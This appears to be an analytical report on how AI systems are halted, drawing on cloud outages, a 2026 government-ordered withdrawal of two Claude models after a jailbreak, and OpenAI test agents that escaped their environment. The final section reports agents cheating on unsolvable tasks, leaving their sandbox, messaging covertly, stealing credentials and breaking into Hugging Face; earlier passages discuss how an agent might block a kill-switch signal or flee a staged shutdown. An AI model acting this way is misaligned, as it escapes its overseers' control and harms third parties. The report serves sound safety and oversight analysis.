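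AI services were the last to recover. Some customers of Vertex AI Online Prediction, which runs customers' AI models, had trouble until 6:18 PM, seven and a half hours after the outage began. This suggests that even a short halt can cause a long interruption.

According to Google's first account of the incident, the outage did not affect existing "IaaS resources", a category that includes rented virtual machines. An AI agent on one of those machines would presumably have kept working, as at Amazon. Its owner might have had trouble deleting the machine, since Google lists its virtual machine service, identity service and web console among the affected products. The owner might also not have known why, because the outage took down Google's status page, which delayed the first public notice until about an hour after the crashes started. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it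 ran on Google Cloud.

Google concluded that it should have put the new checks behind a feature flag, a setting that turns on new code gradually, and that testing would then have caught the fault. A reliability engineer questions this in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), because the fault had stayed hidden for two weeks in real use. The doubt seems justified, because a feature flag limits how many customers a fault can reach, but the fault can't be found until someone runs the faulty code. By 12 June, Google might well have turned the flag on everywhere.

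### A switch that needed the system that failed

Cloudflare went down on the same day. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) says an outside cloud provider triggered the outage, and the headline of CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* identifies that provider as Google. The provider ran part of the central storage behind Workers KV, a service that supplies settings and login data to much of Cloudflare's own software. About 90% of requests to Workers KV failed, and the outage lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes.

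Cloudflare's WARP software runs on employees' laptops and sends their traffic through Cloudflare's network. The emergency override that can disconnect WARP was unavailable during the outage because it depended on Workers KV.

Cloudflare now offers its customers two versions of its emergency disconnect switch that work without its infrastructure. According to Cloudflare's *Emergency Disconnect*, a page of product documentation, the software on each device can regularly check a web address that the customer runs or watch a file on the device. A similar design could suit an AI agent. A small program next to the agent would check a signal on another company's servers, and the agent would have no permission to change the program or the signal. The owner would have to decide whether the agent stops or continues when the program can't reach the signal. If it stops, any network fault that cuts off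 the signal would halt the agent. If it continues, anyone able to block the signal, possibly including the agent, could disable the switch.

Other switches did work that day, but they weakened security. Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, was keeping visitors out of websites, so engineers used kill switches to turn off the failing calls. While those switches were on, an attacker might have been able to reuse a token, the proof that a visitor has passed the test. Cloudflare says that bots still could not pass the test.

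The outage also disrupted Access, a Cloudflare product that companies use to control who can reach their internal systems. All logins that relied on a person's identity failed, because Cloudflare designed Access to refuse entry when it cannot check who someone is. Logins with service tokens, which are credentials for programs, kept working. An AI agent with a service token could have kept entering a company's systems while the employee trying to stop it could not log in. Some remote sessions that were already open also failed to save their logs, so there might have been no complete record of the commands in them.

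Workers AI, the service through which Cloudflare runs AI models for customers, gets its settings and routing from Workers KV, so the storage fault in effect halted every model on the service. Someone could presumably halt the models on purpose by cutting off the storage, but that would also cause the disruption that Cloudflare's customers had that day, when logins failed and over 90% of requests to Cloudflare's video service returned errors.

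### Unreachable chatbots on 18 November

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 was its worst since 2019. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces it to a file read by the company's bot-detection software. A change to a database's permissions put duplicate entries in the file, which doubled its size. The software could hold 200 entries and failed when it received more.

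Cloudflare sends out a new version of the file every few minutes. At first only some of the database servers had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, which seemed more likely when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' servers, happened to go down at the same time. The engineers took about two hours to become confident that the file was the cause, and then replaced it with an older copy. A kill switch for bot detection would have helped little during those two hours, because nobody knew to turn off bot detection. Afterwards, Cloudflare listed more global kill switches among its planned improvements.

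Cloudflare handles traffic between visitors and about 20% of the world's websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). OpenAI (2025) reports that during the outage, some users got errors from its websites, including ChatGPT's, for about three hours. The ChatGPT phone apps worked normally, and OpenAI's backend services and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, "remained healthy". Anthropic's status updates, copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025), list only the Claude.ai website as affected. As SiliconANGLE's headline suggests, though, it looked to many users as if the AI systems themselves had stopped.

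Agents rarely use a chatbot's website, because their software reaches the model through the API and makes its own outgoing connections. OpenAI's account does not mention agents, but the API kept working, so agents that relied on it could presumably still act throughout the outage, except where they needed one of the many websites behind Cloudflare. Taking down an AI company's website would therefore be a poor way to halt an agent. Closing the API would work much better, though a program the agent had already started on another server would keep running.

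Some customers may also have been unable to cancel an agent's key, as with OpenAI's login failure in October. Customers cancel keys at platform.openai.com, one of the sites that failed, and the API would have kept accepting the key in the meantime.

Cloudflare's customers had a similar problem. The dashboard's login page uses Turnstile, which was down, so customers who were not already logged in and had no API token could not change their settings. Changes to Access failed or spread very slowly, while existing Access sessions continued. An intruder who was already logged in could therefore have stayed in, and the customer might have been unable to remove them.

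### The kill switch that caused an outage

Seventeen days later, on 5 December, a kill switch took down part of Cloudflare's network. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually changing the company's firewall to inspect larger requests, to protect customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger size. No customer traffic depended on the tool, so the engineers turned it off with the firewall's kill switch. They followed the written procedure and had used the switch several times before.

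The firewall checks each request against a list of rules. Most rules do something simple, such as blocking or logging the request, but an "execute" rule runs a second list of rules and collects the results. The testing tool used an "execute" rule, and nobody had ever applied the kill switch to one.

The switch worked, and the firewall skipped the rule without running the second list. But code that ran later tried to fetch the rule's results, as it did for any "execute" rule, and failed because there were none. Visitors got an error page instead of the website. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. The bug had been in the code for many years. Customers on a newer version of Cloudflare's software had no errors, so the damage was smaller than if everyone had been on the older version.

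The engineer who questioned Google's conclusions calls himself "a huge fan of killswitches" in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), but he warns that every reliability feature adds complexity, which creates new ways to fail. Cloudflare's engineers also had little need for such a fast switch. The protection against the React vulnerability was urgent, but they could probably have turned off an internal testing tool gradually.

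The closest AI counterpart to an "execute" rule is probably an agent whose results other programs wait for. A company might use its switch many times on simple chatbots without trouble, then use it on an agent that approves payments or assigns work to other agents. The agent would stop, but the programs waiting for it might crash or flood the network with repeated requests. A useful test of the switch therefore has to include the programs that depend on the agent.

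Testing also has to cover unusual conditions. Google Cloud's incident log describes how an emergency system failed in a British data centre in October 2026. After a routine generator test turned up problems, staff disconnected one of the building's two main power lines for repairs. Six days after the test, a cable fault cut the other line. The generators should have started, but their controller did not start them because it was measuring voltage on the far side of the disconnected line, where there was still power. Staff then tried to switch to a standby line remotely, but the same controller blocked the command because of the same reading. The batteries ran out, and the main disruption took just over six hours to resolve. An override that relies on the same sensor as the automatic system is likely to fail along with it.

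### What happens when a check fails

Engineers also have to choose what a system does when one of its checks stops working. A system that "fails open" lets requests through unchecked, and one that "fails closed" refuses them. After its June outage, Google planned to make Service Control fail open. Cloudflare said in May 2026 that it prefers to "fail stale", which means using the last settings that worked. If there are no such settings, the system fails open or closed depending on the product.

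These choices keep websites online, but they can make an agent harder to halt. If an owner limits an agent with a quota, a quota check that fails open could remove the limit just when something has gone wrong. A system that fails stale could keep applying permissions the owner has revoked. Failing closed avoids both problems, but it can lock out the people who need to respond, as Access did in June.

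Google's Gemini models seem to fail closed, at least in part. On 27 February 2026, a faulty configuration change disrupted their shared safety filter. According to Google's log, customers in the United States and users of the worldwide interface got more errors than usual from every Gemini model on Google's cloud for almost two hours. Google does not mention any requests skipping the filter. Failing closed is probably the right default for a safety filter, but it means that a fault in one shared component can interrupt a whole family of models.

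Cloudflare advises customers of its security products to write down in advance when they would choose to fail open, and to make sure the right people have authority to trigger a disconnection. The same advice would help a company that runs AI agents, because these decisions are hard to make during an incident.

### Speed against staged rollout

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published after the two outages, attributes both to bad settings changes that reached its whole network within seconds, before anyone could notice. Cloudflare already released new software gradually, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, and the system reversed an update automatically if errors rose. The plan was to release settings changes the same way. Cloudflare wrote that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary", and by May 2026 it had moved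 most of its internal settings to gradual rollout.

Halting a harmful AI system may be one of the cases that require speed. A staged rollout runs a change on a few machines for long enough to reveal a problem, and meanwhile the AI system keeps running on all the others. Suppose a company stops 1% of an AI system's copies at once, and has stopped 10% after ten minutes, 50% after twenty and all of them after thirty. The average copy then runs for about 24 minutes longer than with an instant stop. That average may understate the harm, because failover can pass the stopped copies' work to those still running, and the harm might then not fall much until the last stage. A capable agent might also notice that some of its copies had disappeared and use the remaining time to move elsewhere.

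An instant stop carries the risk that Cloudflare took in December. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how fast the harm is growing and how much damage a faulty halt could do. An instant stop is probably justified for an agent that is draining bank accounts, but probably not for one that gives millions of people bad cooking advice and that hospitals also use for their records.

Rollout accounted for only part of the delay in the 2025 incidents. The times below come from the companies' reports and are measured from the start of each incident.

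| | Google, 12 June | Cloudflare, 18 November | Cloudflare, 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one bad change to spread | Seconds | Seconds, with a new file every five minutes | About 1 minute |
| Engineers know the cause | 10 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes | Not stated |
| Main fix in place | 40 minutes | About 3 hours | 25 minutes |
| Last service recovers | About 7 hours 30 minutes | About 5 hours 40 minutes | 25 minutes |

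In December, Cloudflare's alarms went off three minutes after the change. Engineers sent the reversal 21 minutes later, and it took about a minute to take effect. Part of the reason for the delay, according to Cloudflare's plan, is that in both outages its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so its engineers can lose access to those systems when the products fail.

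Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 important services and extended emergency access beyond the handful of people who had it before. On 7 April 2026, it held a drill with more than 200 staff. Wider access makes it more likely that someone who can use a switch is available in an emergency, but it also gives an attacker, or an AI agent that steals passwords, more accounts to target.

A company can avoid much of the conflict between speed and caution by testing a switch in stages on ordinary days, on every kind of system it might have to stop, and skipping the stages only in a real emergency. It would have to repeat the tests as the software changes, because a switch that passed earlier tests may later be applied to a new kind of rule that they didn't cover.

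## The worldwide withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

Late on 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off all customers worldwide from its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The US government had ordered the company that afternoon to keep foreigners from using them. Google Cloud and Cloudflare had used emergency switches to turn off parts of their own code. Anthropic's shutdown was harder in one respect, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to its models and had to remove them too.

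### Two models and a way round the safeguards

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic rates it above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and Anthropic says its stronger safeguards kept users from getting any unique hacking abilities out of it. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked users' requests and the model's answers. If a request looked like part of a cyberattack, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replied instead.

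A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic expected people to find some, so it set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak would then get answers only to requests within that margin, without unlocking the model's dangerous abilities.

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws.

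*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

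### The 90-minute deadline and the directive

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 PM Eastern time in which officials cited a "national security threat" without giving details and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. These accounts could both be true if the deadline came after hours of talks, though Nolan's source on Anthropic's side said the government had given no earlier sign that it saw a national security threat.

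Some reports conflate the deadline with the export order that followed. A summary of the Washington Post's article by Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues, *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*, describes the government ordering the model offline and giving Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The deadline almost certainly came first, because Anthropic received the written directive at 5:21 PM, nearly three hours after a 90-minute deadline set at 1 PM would have expired. Nolan gives the same order of events. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) describes the 90 minutes as a chance to remove the models before facing licensing restrictions, so the government apparently issued the directive because Anthropic missed the deadline.

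The withdrawal itself is easier to time. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute and recorded when it stopped answering. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduce official status notices. The table gives Eastern times, converted on the assumption that IsDown's are in UTC, which fits the other records.

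| Time on 12 June | Event | Time since the directive |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 PM | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes | |
| 5:21 PM | The directive arrives | 0 |
| 8:50 PM | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01 PM | Willison can still use Fable 5 | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26 PM | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:58 PM | Willison's script gets its last answer | 4 h 37 min |
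| 9:59 PM | Willison's script gets its first error | 4 h 38 min |

The withdrawal therefore took about nine hours from the first firm demand and just over four and a half hours from the written order. Anthropic probably spent much of that time deciding what to do. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, read the letter, realised that it meant taking the models offline, and called the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic has not explained the rest of the delay. The 69 minutes between its public notice and Willison's first error are probably the best available guide to how long the technical work took, although that work may have started before the notice.

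Willison's script is also the best public evidence that the halt worked. It covers only one customer on one of Anthropic's interfaces.

### Removal from Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Lutnick sent the directive only to Anthropic, which passed the instruction on to its hosts. AWS complied and told customers that the withdrawal applied to all users in all regions and that other Claude models still worked.

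GitHub, which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 throughout its coding assistant, Copilot, on the same day (GitHub, 2026). The evidence is weaker for Google's cloud and for Foundry, Microsoft's service for using AI models. Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade site, lists both among the platforms that lost access. Anthropic indirectly confirmed this on 30 June by promising to re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry. None of these accounts includes a time for Google or Foundry, so customers there may have lost access earlier or later than Willison did.

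Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some Glasswing members could still use Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had restricted because of its ability to find vulnerabilities. Dragos, an industrial security company, confirmed that it still had access. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join the programme but learned that it could no longer take part. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who could use the model.

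Anthropic also kept the new models. It spent the next two weeks building and testing a better safeguard for Fable 5, which presumably required running the model. It could later restore the service without rebuilding anything.

### What happened to customers' work

Willison's script received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8 instead. The State of AI, another trade site, reports that running sessions ended in errors and that new requests went to a weaker model. That may be true of some of Anthropic's apps, but the interface Willison used did not switch models automatically.

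Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to remove it. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, still offered the model in its chat assistant after the cut-off. GitLab's incident record, *Duo* (2026), describes errors for everyone who selected Fable 5 and high error rates in the software behind the assistant. GitLab then deployed a fix that removed Fable 5, and users had to choose another model manually. Netlify, a web hosting company that also passes customers' requests on to AI models, posted a notice of failed requests about six and a half hours after Willison lost access, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

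An agent that relied on Fable 5 alone would have stopped at its next request to the model. An agent set to fall back on Opus 4.8 could have carried on with the same tools and credentials. Customers have good reason to build in such a fallback in case of outages, but it means that withdrawing a model does not necessarily halt the agents that use it. To stop a particular agent, someone would also have to cancel its keys or shut down its software.

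The disruption would probably have been worse if Fable 5 had been on sale for a year. It had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and most could return to the model they had used the week before.

### How an order about foreigners became a halt for everyone

The directive required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The directive did not mention a shutdown. US export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful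 resident of the United States, and any organisation incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic already tried to keep its models from users in hostile countries. A user's network address gives their rough location but not their nationality. A French student in Boston and an American in the next room can have the same address, but the order treated them differently. The problem is worse when people use the models through another company. Requests from GitLab's users would normally reach Anthropic under GitLab's credentials, so Anthropic might not know who those users were, let alone their nationalities.

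The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so cutting off everyone was the only quick way to be sure of complying. With more time, it could perhaps have asked customers for proof of nationality. The letter also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

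Anthropic could cut off individual customers or models because its records let it sort requests that way, but it could not sort them by nationality. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that some weeks before 12 June, Anthropic had revoked one telecommunications company's access to Mythos after the White House objected to the company's ties to the Chinese Communist Party. On that date, Anthropic withdrew two models and left the others running.

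The same problem could arise with a misbehaving agent. A developer can easily carry out an order to cancel one customer's key if it knows whose key it is. But if it is ordered to stop every agent that is committing fraud, it may end up shutting down access for everyone, because account records don't show which agents are committing fraud.

The government may have wanted a complete shutdown anyway. An anonymous US official told Axios that when Amodei pointed out that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. But another anonymous official had told Axios in June, "We never wanted this to happen". If the first account is right, finding a way to exclude only foreigners would probably not have satisfied the government.

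### The staged return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. According to the US official, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, found the first changes inadequate and asked for more. The final classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which remains a small inconvenience for Fable 5's users.

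Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of approved organisations. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 companies and institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as also exempting foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. This solved the nationality problem, since Anthropic only had to check whether an organisation was on the list. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

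The government withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. It reopened its own services first and promised to restore access through the three clouds as soon as possible. Access seems to have returned quickly, at least at Amazon and GitHub. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working on Amazon's service on 1 July, and GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot the same day.

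Fable 5 was offline for almost 19 days. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous systems, notes that the model's return came in stages and depended on evidence. It argues that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect how systems return to service. The decision to halt had involved much less review. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

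### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, but he did not describe the jailbreak or explain what such users might do with it. Officials gave reporters further reasons, complaining that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's report seriously and had let the Chinese-linked telecommunications company use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem.

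Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. If those tests are right, the withdrawal did little to restrict this ability, because customers could still use most of the models that had it.

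Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also had outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter urging the government to lift the restrictions. The US official said the government ran its own tests, but the public accounts do not include the results. The public evidence favors Anthropic's position on this jailbreak. The government may still have been right to act on the first day, when it could not easily rule out that a worse jailbreak would follow.

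Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed standard for how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a halt. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on added ability.

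Anthropic also objected to the process. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe AI systems, but wants it to do so under a law with clear and fair procedures. The legal basis for this order was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and members of Congress have since introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Anthropic complied with the order while objecting to it, so the weak legal basis did not prevent the halt.

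Allied governments worried less about the jailbreak than about their dependence on American decisions. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reported that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that the United States could cut off their projects without warning. French politicians from the far right to the far left took the order as proof that Europe could not rely on foreign companies for strategic technology, according to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*. At a G7 meeting during the withdrawal, allies called for cooperation on safety standards. Washington could order a worldwide halt more easily because the developer and its main hosts were in one country, but that concentration also gives other countries a reason to build AI systems that Washington could not halt.

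### Amazon as host, investor and source of the warning

Amazon rented computers to Anthropic, sold its models, owned part of the company and supplied the warning that led to the withdrawal. Hosting the models helped Amazon with detection. Its researchers were testing Fable 5 within days of release, and its chief executive could reach a cabinet secretary the same day. An independent researcher with the same report might have waited weeks for a reply.

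Amazon could presumably have stopped selling Fable 5 on its own cloud as soon as it found the jailbreak. There is no public sign that it did so before Anthropic's request on the evening of 12 June. Acting alone would have achieved little, because customers could have bought the same model from Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. Amazon had far more effect by talking to the government, which could give an order to Anthropic, the one company that controlled the model everywhere.

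Amazon's motives are hard to judge. It stood to lose money if the withdrawal damaged Anthropic, which makes a cynical explanation less likely. But the two companies compete in AI, and people may suspect a rival's warning even when it is honest. Amazon told Axios that governments often seek its advice on security risks, and declined to discuss the conversations. In Nolan's account, which draws on sources familiar with Amazon, Jassy raised the matter himself. A regulator that relies on hosts for warnings would need a way to check them quickly, preferably before ordering a halt.

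### If Anthropic had refused

Anthropic disagreed with the order but carried it out within hours. If it had refused, the government would have had to close Anthropic's own interface and also go to the models' hosts, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each host would have needed to find the copies of the two models on machines that were also running other Claude models. A host that could not tell them apart might have had to stop every Claude model. The threat of criminal penalties made a refusal unlikely, but a developer in another country might feel safer ignoring such a threat.

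The models did not resist the withdrawal either. The government feared what people might do with Fable 5, and nobody accused the model of acting on its own. As far as anyone has reported, it had not copied its weights to other computers or obtained credentials unknown to Anthropic. Closing the official routes to the model was therefore enough to stop its use. If someone had already stolen the weights, the thief could have kept running them for all 19 days.

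Although the developer was willing and the model did not resist, nine hours passed between the first firm demand and the cut-off. *The Once and Future Fable 2*, a commentary on the case, argues that governments will sometimes insist on taking down a model, so people should plan beforehand how to do it well. A developer could start by agreeing with each host on who will take the call, and by practising removing a single model while the others keep running. It could also keep a list of customers, such as hospitals and cyber-defenders, who would need another model at once. Opus 4.8 was available to replace Fable 5 in June, but an order covering every Claude model would have left those customers looking for a new supplier that night.

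## The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public to download. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had lost control of them during a test without realizing it. Nobody at Hugging Face knew whose agents they were, whereas the US government had known which company to call about Claude Fable 5 a month earlier. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the agents on 19 July and discovered a day later that they were the ones that had broken into Hugging Face.

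### The test and the agents that left it

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, also took part.

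OpenAI let outside investigators study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. They could not rule out that it misled them, because the same model had taken part in the intrusion.

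Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents looked for ways to cheat and escaped from their isolated test environment onto the internet. The investigators believe they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score them. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they were trying to get around.

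The table gives the main events, with times in UTC.

| Date | Outside OpenAI | Inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | | After an outage, staff revoke the agents' credentials, rebuild the software they had misused, and resume testing |
| 8 July | | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July | Agents take over an application hosted by Modal, a cloud company | |
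| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | |
| 12 July | | Many agents stop at about 01:30, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents | Agents turn back to OpenAI's own network |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | |
| 19 July | | An alert arrives at 12:03, and staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies realise they are investigating the same incident | Staff block any new ExploitGym tests |
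| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents nine days after they first got in, seven days after Hugging Face locked them out, and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Perez, who analysed some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, mistakenly counts the four days from when Hugging Face stopped the intrusion.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. The staff on call on 27 June correctly linked the alert to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI took down the software the agents were using to exchange messages, and rebuilding it erased those messages. The agents had a new way to communicate by 8 July, one day after testing resumed. The research model had trained while the earlier messages were available, so it had presumably already learned to look for such channels.

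### The hosts and what they noticed

The agents operated through several other companies' computers. Seetharaman, Satter and Cai reported for Reuters that the agents attacked Hugging Face from an application hosted by Modal. One of Modal's customers had put the application online without requiring a login. Modal states that the agents never got beyond that application. It does not say whether it noticed them, and it could easily have missed them because the customer had designed the application to run code from anyone on the internet. Hugging Face asked Modal on 13 July to lock the agents out.

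OpenAI (2026) reports four accounts at four outside services. The agents used one as a relay, stored data in another, and only looked at the other two. OpenAI's technical report calls the storage company "Organization 1", so its identity is not public.

The agents ran in OpenAI's research environment, at least part of which was on a rented cloud. OpenAI does not name the host. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, quotes an OpenAI talk that mentions Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing passwords and keys, which suggests that some of the environment ran on Microsoft's cloud. None of the companies' accounts mentions a warning from a host. The host would have seen a well-known customer running a great many AI agents, which is normal for OpenAI.

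At least one automated defence did react on 10 July, when Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. This blocked a few requests, but apparently nobody saw it as a sign of anything worse.

### Stopping the intrusion and stopping the agents

Hugging Face could protect its own systems without knowing whose agents had attacked them. It closed the flaws the agents had used, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its AI-assisted monitoring with spotting the intrusion, but doesn't give the time of the first alert. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents broke in on a Saturday and were inside for about two and a half days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within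 minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts had taken longer to reach someone at weekends.

The lockout ended the harm to Hugging Face but left the surviving agents running. OpenAI says they attacked its own network again from 13 to 19 July. They could as easily have moved on to another company, which would then have had to detect them and lock them out.

The nearest thing to an early halt at the source seems to have been an accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but they don't know which, and OpenAI does not explain the stoppage in its report. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents still downloaded Hugging Face's private source code almost a day later. They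 had been sharing credentials and tools in their messages, so they could continue without the coordinators.

The deliberate halt began on 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes after that day's alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before staff began stopping the tests.

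Finishing the halt took another ten days. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down and had locked away the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the intrusion. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been getting little traffic. OpenAI had missed this version at first, even though it controlled all of these systems and was looking for them.

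Stopping the agents also did not remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code from the earlier attacks on OpenAI's servers and used them to regain administrator access. If a company stops every running agent but does not remove such material, the next group may find it easier to gain access.

### How the two companies found the operator

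Three days after the lockout, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not which model was involved. In its announcement, the company considered two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an unrestricted open-weight model. It did not mention the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own test.

To investigate the breach, Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. A defender that relies entirely on a few commercial models may be unable to use any of them when it needs to trace an attacker.

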